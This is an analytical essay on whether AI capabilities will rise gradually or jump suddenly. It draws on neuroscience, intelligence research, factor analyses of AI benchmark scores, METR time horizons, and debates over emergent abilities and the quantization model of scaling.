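- **One graphics card may be far too little.** If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections needs one byte, the total is 100 terabytes. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes holds about a three-thousandth of that.

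The third objection would weaken his forecast the most, because developers could add the missing pieces to systems that are already powerful and widely used. A jump would still be possible, but an obscure project would be much less likely to cause it. The objection about memory applies only if a machine needs a stored value for every connection, and nobody knows whether it does.

Byrnes expected superintelligence in perhaps 5 to 25 years, but one commenter saw no reason for the discovery it would require to come so soon, given how long neuroscientists have been looking. Another pointed out that experiments have become cheap. By one rough estimate, a training run that uses as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025. This makes a search by small groups more plausible, but it doesn't show there is anything simple to find. Byrnes believes language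 models will never reach superintelligence but says he isn't arguing for that in the essay, so a reader who thinks they will has little reason to accept the rest.

### The rest of the brain

About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, whose circuits are very different from those of the cortex. It helps to time and correct movements, and probably thoughts as well. The basal ganglia help to select actions and learn from reward. The hippocampus forms new memories of events. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for severe epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and scored 112 on an IQ test, but he couldn't remember new people or events for more than a few minutes. He could still get better at drawing while looking in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. The brain evidently has a separate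 mechanism for long-term memory of events, and another for improving at a skill.

The cortex is not completely uniform either. Parts of the motor cortex barely have the fourth layer, which receives much of the incoming signal in other areas. Neurons are unusually dense in the primary visual cortex of primates. In 2016 researchers used scans of 210 people to divide each hemisphere into 180 areas that differ in structure, activity or connections. These differences might be adjustments to a single design, like the settings DeepMind changed when it moved AlphaZero from Go to chess, or they might be 180 separate designs. Anatomy alone doesn't show which is right, and the number of hard problems could be anywhere from one to 180.

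### Modules, grammar and ants

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, leading advocates of *massive modularity*, argue that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve our ancestors' problems. Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must turn over only those that could break the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter of people correctly choose A and 7. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, about three quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the under-age customer. Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for catching cheats.

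The philosopher Jerry Fodor had made modules famous in 1983, but he confined them to perception, language and similar systems. He thought massive modularity was badly mistaken. He argued that before a cheat detector can work, something must pick out social exchanges from everything else a person sees and hears, and this requires a mechanism that can deal with every kind of situation. Fodor also held that reasoning can't be modular because any fact may turn out to be relevant to any question. His criticism implies fewer separate problems, but it doesn't suggest a quick solution, since he thought nobody had any idea how the general part works.

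Noam Chomsky made a similar case for language. Children everywhere master complicated grammar within a few years, from speech full of gaps and mistakes, so he argued that much of grammar must be inborn. Inborn grammar may help children, but language models have since learned excellent grammar with no grammatical rules built in. The largest are trained on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps tens of millions in the first several years. But models trained on 100 million words or fewer have also learned a good deal of English grammar.

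The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects general-purpose learning altogether because he argues that different problems require different computations. For example, a desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, which requires it to keep a running total of its movements. If it goes 30 metres north and 40 metres east, home is 50 metres away to the south-west. If an experimenter moves the ant to a new place before it runs home, it runs the same distance in the same direction and misses the nest, so it isn't following landmarks. A general process of association would not produce that total unless something performed the addition.

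Gallistel's examples are convincing about ants but have limited relevance to machines. Evolution had to give a tiny animal a working skill before its first trip, while engineers can supply more data, a satellite navigation receiver or a few lines of trigonometry. So a mechanism that evolution found useful is not necessarily a subproblem that AI researchers must solve.

### Why people's test scores rise together

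People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, *g*. In a typical set of tests, one factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores. This pattern alone does not show that intelligence is mostly one thing.

Expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and stereos, so a statistician would find a general factor of car quality. Engineers would still have to design each part separately. In people, good nutrition or a lack of harmful mutations could similarly produce a general factor of intelligence by improving many unrelated mechanisms at once. That factor also describes only how people differ, so even an essential mechanism contributes nothing to it if it works equally well in everyone.

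Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the correlations could arise with no common cause at all. In their *mutualism* model, abilities help one another to develop, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. Each ability *x*ᵢ grows according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is its rate of growth, *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability *j*. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

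*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Suppose there are ten abilities, every *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.07, and the levels *K*ᵢ are independent of each other and vary equally across people. Any two finished abilities then correlate at 0.42, and a single factor accounts for 48 percent of the differences. Testers find about the same, although the model contains ten separate mechanisms and no general one.

Mutualism only partly supports the case for gradual progress. It is compatible with the premise that there are many mechanisms, but it contradicts the premise that they are independent. In the example, raising *K*ᵢ for one ability by 1 point raises that ability by 1.11 points and each of the other nine by 0.18. The total gain is 2.7 points, and more than half of it is in the other nine abilities. Test scores alone can't show whether mutualism or a common cause is responsible, and the same problem applies to the common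 factor in AI benchmark scores.

### From chimpanzee to human

The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, and the two genomes match at about 99 percent of the positions that geneticists can align. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts. Yet people have developed the technology to travel to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. Yudkowsky argued in his 2013 report that evolution had little time for a thorough redesign, so fairly modest improvements to a brain must be able to produce enormous gains in ability. If AI follows the same course, a little more progress could take it from chimpanzee-level ability to far beyond human ability.

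The biological change was gradual from one generation to the next. Tomasik calls it a "soft" takeoff because no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. If brains tripled in size over 3 million years, with 25 years to a generation, each generation's brains were on average about 0.001 percent larger than the last. But Yudkowsky's point is about how much effect a given improvement has, and a gradual rise in brain size could still have carried our ancestors past a threshold.

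Brain size alone doesn't explain the result. Long-finned pilot whales have roughly twice as many neurons in the main part of the cortex as people do, but they have no technology, though having flippers would make it hard to develop any. If something about the organisation of the human brain made the difference, the comparison with chimpanzees gives some support to the idea of a missing part, but we can't tell from it what the part was or whether AI lacks it.

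Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or do science. Chimpanzees are very bad at both, so a fairly small change toward those abilities could make a huge difference. AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they would pick up such an easy gain early. This is a good reply as long as developers are aiming at the right ability. If they train systems to pass tests and answer questions, but the ability that matters most is learning a new job over several months, they are more like evolution than Christiano's argument assumes.

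The other reply gives much of the credit to culture. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Byrnes treats farming as something the brain invented without straightforward preparation. A commenter answered that hunter-gatherers had long burned land to attract game and encouraged useful plants to grow, which makes farming look more like a late stage of an old practice.

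Intelligence is a poor substitute for this store of knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They ate a local plant called nardoo, but although their brains were as good as anyone's, they apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely. An experiment published in 2007 suggests how people acquire such knowledge. Children aged two and a half did no better than chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but scored about twice as high on social tasks, including learning from a demonstration. A modest improvement in learning from others could have been enough for people to start accumulating knowledge, which thousands of generations then added to.

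That fits Hanson's view that powerful minds need a vast amount of content, but it doesn't mean a machine would acquire that content slowly. People had to discover it piece by piece, whereas language models have already absorbed much of the written record. AI may therefore have already had most of the gain that culture gave our ancestors, spread over several years and in public. The remaining gain could be large if current systems make poor use of what they read, for example because they can't reliably tell good ideas from bad ones. A system that could do so would not have to wait for people to produce that knowledge, because it is already written down.

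## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

If one method drives many abilities, an AI system that improves on one kind of test should improve on others too. If the subproblems are separate, some abilities should stall while others improve. Researchers have compared hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks and found both patterns. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science as well, but one of the best chatbots of 2025 scored zero on remembering what a user had told it the day before.

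*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme possibilities as statistical models. In the first, each benchmark measures a separate ability, so a score on one doesn't help predict the score on another. In the second, a single ability accounts for everything the scores have in common. Real scores are much closer to the single-ability model, but several things could produce this pattern even if the underlying problems were separate.

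### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain a large table of scores. Here are five invented models and four tests.

| Model | Maths | Science | Coding | Computer use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 26 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 43 | 37 | 35 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| D | 57 | 63 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| E | 88 | 82 | 76 | 74 | 80 |

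Each model's score on every test is within 10 points of its average, although the scores across all models run from 12 to 88. Differences between the models' averages account for 93 percent of the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean). Most of the rest arises because models A and E are better at maths and science than at coding and computer use, while B and D are the other way round.

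Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis, which divides all the variation into components. Factor analysis divides only the variation the tests share, so percentages from the two methods aren't quite comparable.

The 93 percent depends heavily on which models are in the table. Suppose the five models kept the same strengths and weaknesses but their averages ran only from 44 to 56, as they might if five companies released them in the same month. The average would then account for 36 percent of the variance, and the contrast for 40 percent. The models are equally specialised in both cases, but specialisation accounts for a smaller share of the variance when the gap between the weakest and the strongest is wide.

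### How far one number goes

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 language models from 21 families, which are sets of models built in much the same way but at different sizes. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The largest component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

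Within each family, a model's value *S* on the largest component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of *C*, the computing power used to train it:

*S* ≈ *θ* log *C* + *ν*

The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same computing power. Within each family, each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount to the general score. There was no sign that a missing component had held back every ability until it was added.

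The research organisation Epoch AI has turned the idea of one number per model into a regular measurement. Its method appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives every model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b on the same scale. The expected score is

score = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent and *α*_b sets how steep it is for that benchmark. If *α*_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, a model two units higher scores 88 percent, and a model two units lower scores 12 percent. The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests, which matters because most models take only a few. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total.

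Epoch AI publishes the results, on a different scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula assumes a single general ability, so the index isn't evidence for one, and Ho and colleagues admit that this assumption isn't literally true. Better evidence is how closely the formula reproduces real scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation, although Ho and colleagues fitted it to the same scores. A harder test used data from outside the collection on how long a task AI systems can complete. The capability number accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks with enough data.

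The formula's errors tend to depend on which company made the model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software, but several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two companies were training their models for different things.

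In a simpler comparison that doesn't use the formula, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The median for a pair of benchmarks was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, had a median of 0.79, and the median for pairs from different categories was not much lower, at 0.68. These figures are close to the 0.7 threshold Bakshi set for his prediction about symbol grounding and causal reasoning, but the benchmarks don't isolate those two abilities, and the models span several years.

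The newest factor study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026), found a similar pattern for tests meant to resemble paid work. It used a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, with twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (the same model can appear at several effort settings). Only 96 configurations had all twelve scores. Only one factor was larger than random data would produce, a standard test for deciding how many factors to keep. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variation. The four economic benchmarks, which covered professional assignments and multi-step work with software tools, did not form a factor of their own.

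Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict it from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77 percent of the differences in scores on the hidden benchmark, and three factors explained 81 percent. Three factors consistently did slightly better with the prediction methods that fitted best, but the average did better with other methods. So one number captures most of the differences between current models, though it probably misses some further structure.

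Other studies also find a large general component but differ in how many factors they find. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explains 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, and Zhu cites one of 60 models that found eight. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is real. It also depends on the tests, because an analysis can't find an ability they don't measure.

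### Seven abilities that rose and three that did not

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from a list of human abilities instead of a collection of popular benchmarks, and takes the list from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. One common version of that theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which still uses their AI scores. The remaining ten abilities carry 10 points each.

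| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Memory retrieval stayed at 4 because both models recalled facts quickly but made too many up. Neither model had any appreciable ability to store memories, which the tests measure by asking, for example, for an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a draft novel from the day before. A third of the total gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Those gains probably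 came more from deliberate work on images and sound than from better reasoning.

Developers have found ways around some of the gaps. They give models very long *context windows* (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so that a user can supply all of a project's files instead of relying on the model to remember them. They also connect models to search engines to reduce invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience, which would make a long context window only a partial substitute for long-term memory. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

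The scores are rough. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the published examples, but graders may disagree, and equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The scores also describe the systems of 2025. By July 2026 some models could work on a single program for weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56 percent. Working on one task for so long is impressive, but a programmer's files record the work so far, so the task may require less memory than weeks of office work would.

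AI systems also lag in learning on the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an AI system to a new employee or an outside contractor who knows little about the organisation. A system that can do eight-hour tasks therefore can't necessarily do the work an experienced employee does in eight hours.

A profile this uneven is consistent with a single general ability, because Epoch AI's formula also produces uneven profiles. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88 percent on a test of difficulty 0 and 12 percent on a test of difficulty 4. A person may find the second test easier, because the difficulties describe how hard the tests are for machines. On this account, the weak abilities are further along the same scale rather than separate problems, and they will improve once general capability rises far enough.

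As with people's test scores, a general factor reflects only differences, here between models, so a test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to it. The large general factor is therefore no evidence against the possibility that all current systems lack some part of general intelligence.

### Task lengths in different fields

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by *time horizon*. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. METR developed the measure for software and research tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended it to nine other datasets.

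| Field | Time horizon in early to mid-2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving cars | measured differently | about 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the intellectual subjects but improving at about the same rate. If a field's horizon is 50 times shorter than the leaders' but also doubles every four months, the field will reach their present level in just under two years and stay that far behind. If its horizon doubles every 20 months, as driving's did, it will take more than nine years. The length of a takeoff therefore depends less on how uneven the abilities are today than on whether the slowest important one is improving as fast as the others. METR similarly argues that the speed of automation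 will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

Computer use has since caught up on its best-known test, OSWorld, in which a system must complete small jobs in ordinary office programs and web browsers. People complete about 72 percent of the jobs. The best systems of mid-2025 completed a little over 40 percent, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7 percent for its Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of the test. This doesn't show that AI can work at a computer all day, because the typical job takes a person only about two minutes. It also doesn't show that the improvement spread from other abilities, because by then developers were training models specifically to operate software.

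All these comparisons are crude. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20, for software, the field it measures best. METR also says that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between fields. It found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it had no data for most of what people do at work. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks test almost none of the skills they require.

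### Why scores might rise together anyway

Newer models are trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which improves all their scores. A table that mixes models from 2019 and 2025 will show strong correlations for this reason alone, as in the invented table with the wide range of averages. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations.

Researchers can partly correct for this by asking whether a model does better or worse on each test than its release date would predict. This adjustment lowered the largest factor in Zhu's study from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with only 96 configurations the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar correction for 19 models on five tests, and the largest component fell from 90 to 77 percent. A large general component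 remained in both studies. But two models released on the same day can have very different budgets, and the richer developer's model will often be better at everything. Kearns corrected for models' size instead, and according to Zhu the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer also argues that the general component is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, this component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, all close to the top of the scale. A narrow range of overall ability lowers the share even if specialisation hasn't changed. When Krakauer kept the older models in the calculation, the share stayed above 90 percent throughout.

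Another of his results is weaker evidence for hidden specialised abilities than he suggests. After he removed the general component from the five tests, most pairs were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. But removing something close to an average leaves remainders that nearly cancel out within each model. For five tests of equal weight and equal remaining variance, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition maths and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

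Laboratories also train for the tests that customers and journalists look at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs completely separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability.

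Suppose that, in the contingent world, every doubling of spending on an ability adds 10 points to its score and nothing to the score of any other ability. If a company doubles its spending on each of ten abilities every year, all ten scores will rise by 10 points a year. The scores will be perfectly correlated across its successive models, although only the company's budget connects the abilities.

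Epoch AI's data offer a hint of the contingent world, in which abilities rise together only because developers work on all of them. The largest component of models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks created since 2023 accounted for only about half the variance. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that ranked high on it tended to do well on tasks that require a series of actions and poorly on images and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on carrying out tasks. It had not given mathematics similar attention, and its models were not exceptional at it.

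The choice of tests also biases the results, and it can do so in either direction. METR suspects that researchers build benchmarks where they expect progress within months, and such tests are usually cheap to run and easy to mark. That would leave out the abilities most likely to stall. Epoch AI points to the opposite tendency, for tests to attract attention because the best models do badly on them.

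### Abilities nobody trained for

The two worlds differ in what happens to an ability that developers neglect. Suppose a model scores 12 percent on an unusual test that no developer has prepared for, and its successor is two units more capable on the scale used above. If there is one general ability, the successor should score about 50 percent. In the contingent world, its score should stay near 12 percent while scores on familiar tests rise.

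Epoch AI proposes a test of this kind but sees a serious obstacle. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. New puzzles, like those in the ARC-AGI series, come fairly close, but developers can train models on the published examples. A laboratory could run a cleaner experiment by taking two copies of one of its own models, training one further on coding alone, and comparing the copies on everything else. An improvement in, say, legal analysis would then have to come from the coding training, since the copies had the same data and computing power beforehand.

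Some older evidence comes closer to such a test than the recent leaderboards do. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to work out how scores on ordinary benchmarks relate to success at multi-step tasks, then used that relationship to predict the success of stronger models they had set aside. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, and programming scores were the most useful guide. GPT-4's developers had done little training for such tasks, so much of its ability at them probably came from training aimed at other things. That favours the deep world, at least for abilities that draw on text and code. Developers now train heavily for these tasks, so a repeat of the study with current models would be harder to interpret.

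Long-term memory storage may not fit either world. Training sets an ordinary language model's adjustable values, which then stay fixed while people use it, so a stronger model can't remember yesterday's conversation any better than a weaker one until developers add some way to store it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's values as it gains experience. If such a module worked well, long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero while the total score doubled, could improve quickly. The factor studies can't show how much the other abilities would gain from it, because most of their benchmarks give a model everything it needs at the start of each task.

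## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models improve

If general intelligence can arrive suddenly, individual abilities might appear suddenly first, and in 2022 language models seemed to provide dozens of examples. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As training compute increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climb well above that level. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

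Arithmetic was one of the best-known cases. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three models' scores at adding three-digit numbers. The model with 6 billion parameters (the values adjusted in training) was right 1 percent of the time, the one with 13 billion 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion 80 percent. By Wei and colleagues' figures for GPT-3, training the largest model took about thirteen times as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter one.

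Another case shows that experts can misdiagnose what a model is missing. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected its design or training, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The size a model needs for a given ability can also change. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters succeeded where models more than twice its size had failed, perhaps because it had better data.

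### A task with fifty steps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates much of the apparent suddenness. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake fails the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Correct steps, on average | Chance of completing the task |
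|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 of 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 of 50 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 49 of 50 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 of 50 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 of 50 | 95% |

By the product rule, the chance of completing a task with fifty equally reliable steps is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the fiftieth power. When the chance per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the expected number of correct steps rises by a tenth, but the chance of completing the task rises more than a hundredfold. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. A system that completes 0.5 percent of tasks has a 60 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100, so it will probably appear unable to do them at all.

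Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong pieces of an answer instead of marking the whole answer wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used a much larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules: either the answer had to match the correct text exactly, or the model had to rate the right option as the most probable. They also produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row. They claim only that the earlier reports may have been a mirage, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

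Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that as models grew, they assigned higher probabilities to correct answers even before their scores improved. But they added that no one could predict from this when the scores would start to rise.

A common reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people want the whole task finished, and completing 45 of the 50 steps in a bank transfer is of little use. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the meaning of a score depends on what counts as mastering the task as well as on the mathematical form of the scoring rule. Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 is nearly perfect under a rule that counts how many pieces of the answer are wrong, but it is 7,000 too low.

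Forecasters can use reliability per step as an early warning and the completion rate to judge when the ability will start to matter. Someone who knew that a task had 50 steps and saw reliability per step rising steadily through 0.95 could have predicted most of the climb in the completion rate. Outside arithmetic, however, people seldom know how many steps a task has or how to score each one.

The scoring rule also explains only part of the rise in three-digit addition scores. If an answer has three digits and the errors in them are independent, scores of 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting each digit right 43 and 93 percent of the time. Accuracy per digit roughly doubles, while the score rises tenfold, but doubling is still a large gain for a single step in model size.

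Treating steps as independent is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a system that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Suppose a system gets 10 percent of steps wrong, then learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its errors. Its reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and its completion rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. This one ability would help with every long task, but scoring that gives partial credit would hide most of the change, since the average number of correct steps would rise only from 45 to 49.5.

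### Jumps that survive a finer scoring rule

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object to the finer measures that critics of emergence have used. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 25 percent and one of three wrong options the other 75. If it later splits that 75 percent among the wrong options as 27, 24 and 24, its Brier score improves from 1.13 to 0.75, but it still picks the same wrong answer and gives the right one no more probability.

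Du and colleagues also trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested them repeatedly during training. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, after which the scores rose sharply. The sharp rise remained under two continuous scoring rules. Loss predicted the scores well, often regardless of the model's size.

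Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that may explain why researchers keep disagreeing. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, varying only the random starting point within each size. Near the threshold for learning the task, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned it and those that hadn't. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. The two clusters also appeared when the team partly retrained small existing language models and used a continuous scoring rule.

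A laboratory trains only one copy of its most expensive model and can't average over 200, so an ability could surprise it even if the chance of a training run producing that ability had been rising steadily for years.

The best evidence against sudden jumps comes from a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, which Berti and colleagues also summarise. They compared 1,186 published models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp threshold on any of the twelve. Scores changed gradually with size, and on some of the harder benchmarks they fell among the largest models. This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because each developer's models could jump at a different size and the average over hundreds of developers would still be smooth.

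*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the claim that abilities emerge suddenly as contested. For most of the 137 abilities on Wei's original list, no one has yet identified a mechanism inside the model that produces the ability, which is the kind of evidence Berti and colleagues would find most convincing.

### Many small skills and one smooth curve

Loss usually falls smoothly as developers add parameters or data, even when single abilities appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation with three assumptions:

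1. Predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A model has either learned one or it hasn't.
2. Some skills are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. Usefulness follows a power law. The *k*-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1), where *α* is a positive constant.

Suppose every skill removes the same amount of error each time it is useful. After a model has learned the first *n* skills, the remaining error comes from the skills further down the list and is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*α*). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large learns ten times as many skills, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the removable error by the same proportion.

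If *α* is 1, the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. The first skill removes 61 percent of the removable error, the first ten remove 94 percent, and the first hundred remove 99.4 percent. The hundredth removes only 0.006 percent. The model gains that skill in one step, but the drop would be too small to notice on a graph of total error.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem that worked this way, with 500 puzzles that turned up at very different rates. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and its average error fell smoothly. The results from a series of seven real language models were less tidy. Some words became predictable suddenly at one size, but most became easier to predict across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each of these words depends on several skills, though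 they admit that a fully smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

The same idea may apply outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) uses it to explain how AlphaZero improves with size. A few board positions come up very often and most are rare, and their frequencies again follow a power law.

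If the model is right, general intelligence could consist of a huge number of separate skills and still come from one method. Learning one skill wouldn't help with the next, but the same training procedure would find all of them and extra compute would make each arrive sooner, so their arrival dates would be closely linked. There would then be many problems, as the argument from many independent problems claims, but they wouldn't be independent. General ability would still rise gradually, because each skill adds so little.

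A job could still become possible suddenly. If it needs twenty skills that are about equally common, models will learn all twenty at nearly the same size. If some of the skills are much rarer than others, models will improve at the job slowly or, if the work is worthless without all twenty, be unable to do it until they learn the rarest. Michaud and colleagues also concede that real skills may build on one another, in which case one basic skill could hold back many others. This is the missing-part argument on a smaller scale.

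Under the model, a network lacks a rare skill until it has seen the skill used enough times, and soon afterwards the skill is nearly complete. If learning a skill takes a thousand uses, a skill useful once in a million words takes a billion words of text, and one useful once in a billion takes a trillion. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when an ability will arrive by estimating how often it would help with the training text. Rare skills also matter a lot in total. Michaud and colleagues measured an *α* of about 0.083 in real language models. At that value, a model that had learned the million most useful skills would still have about 30 percent of its removable error left. Some valuable abilities, such as running a project for a year, may hardly show up in text at all.

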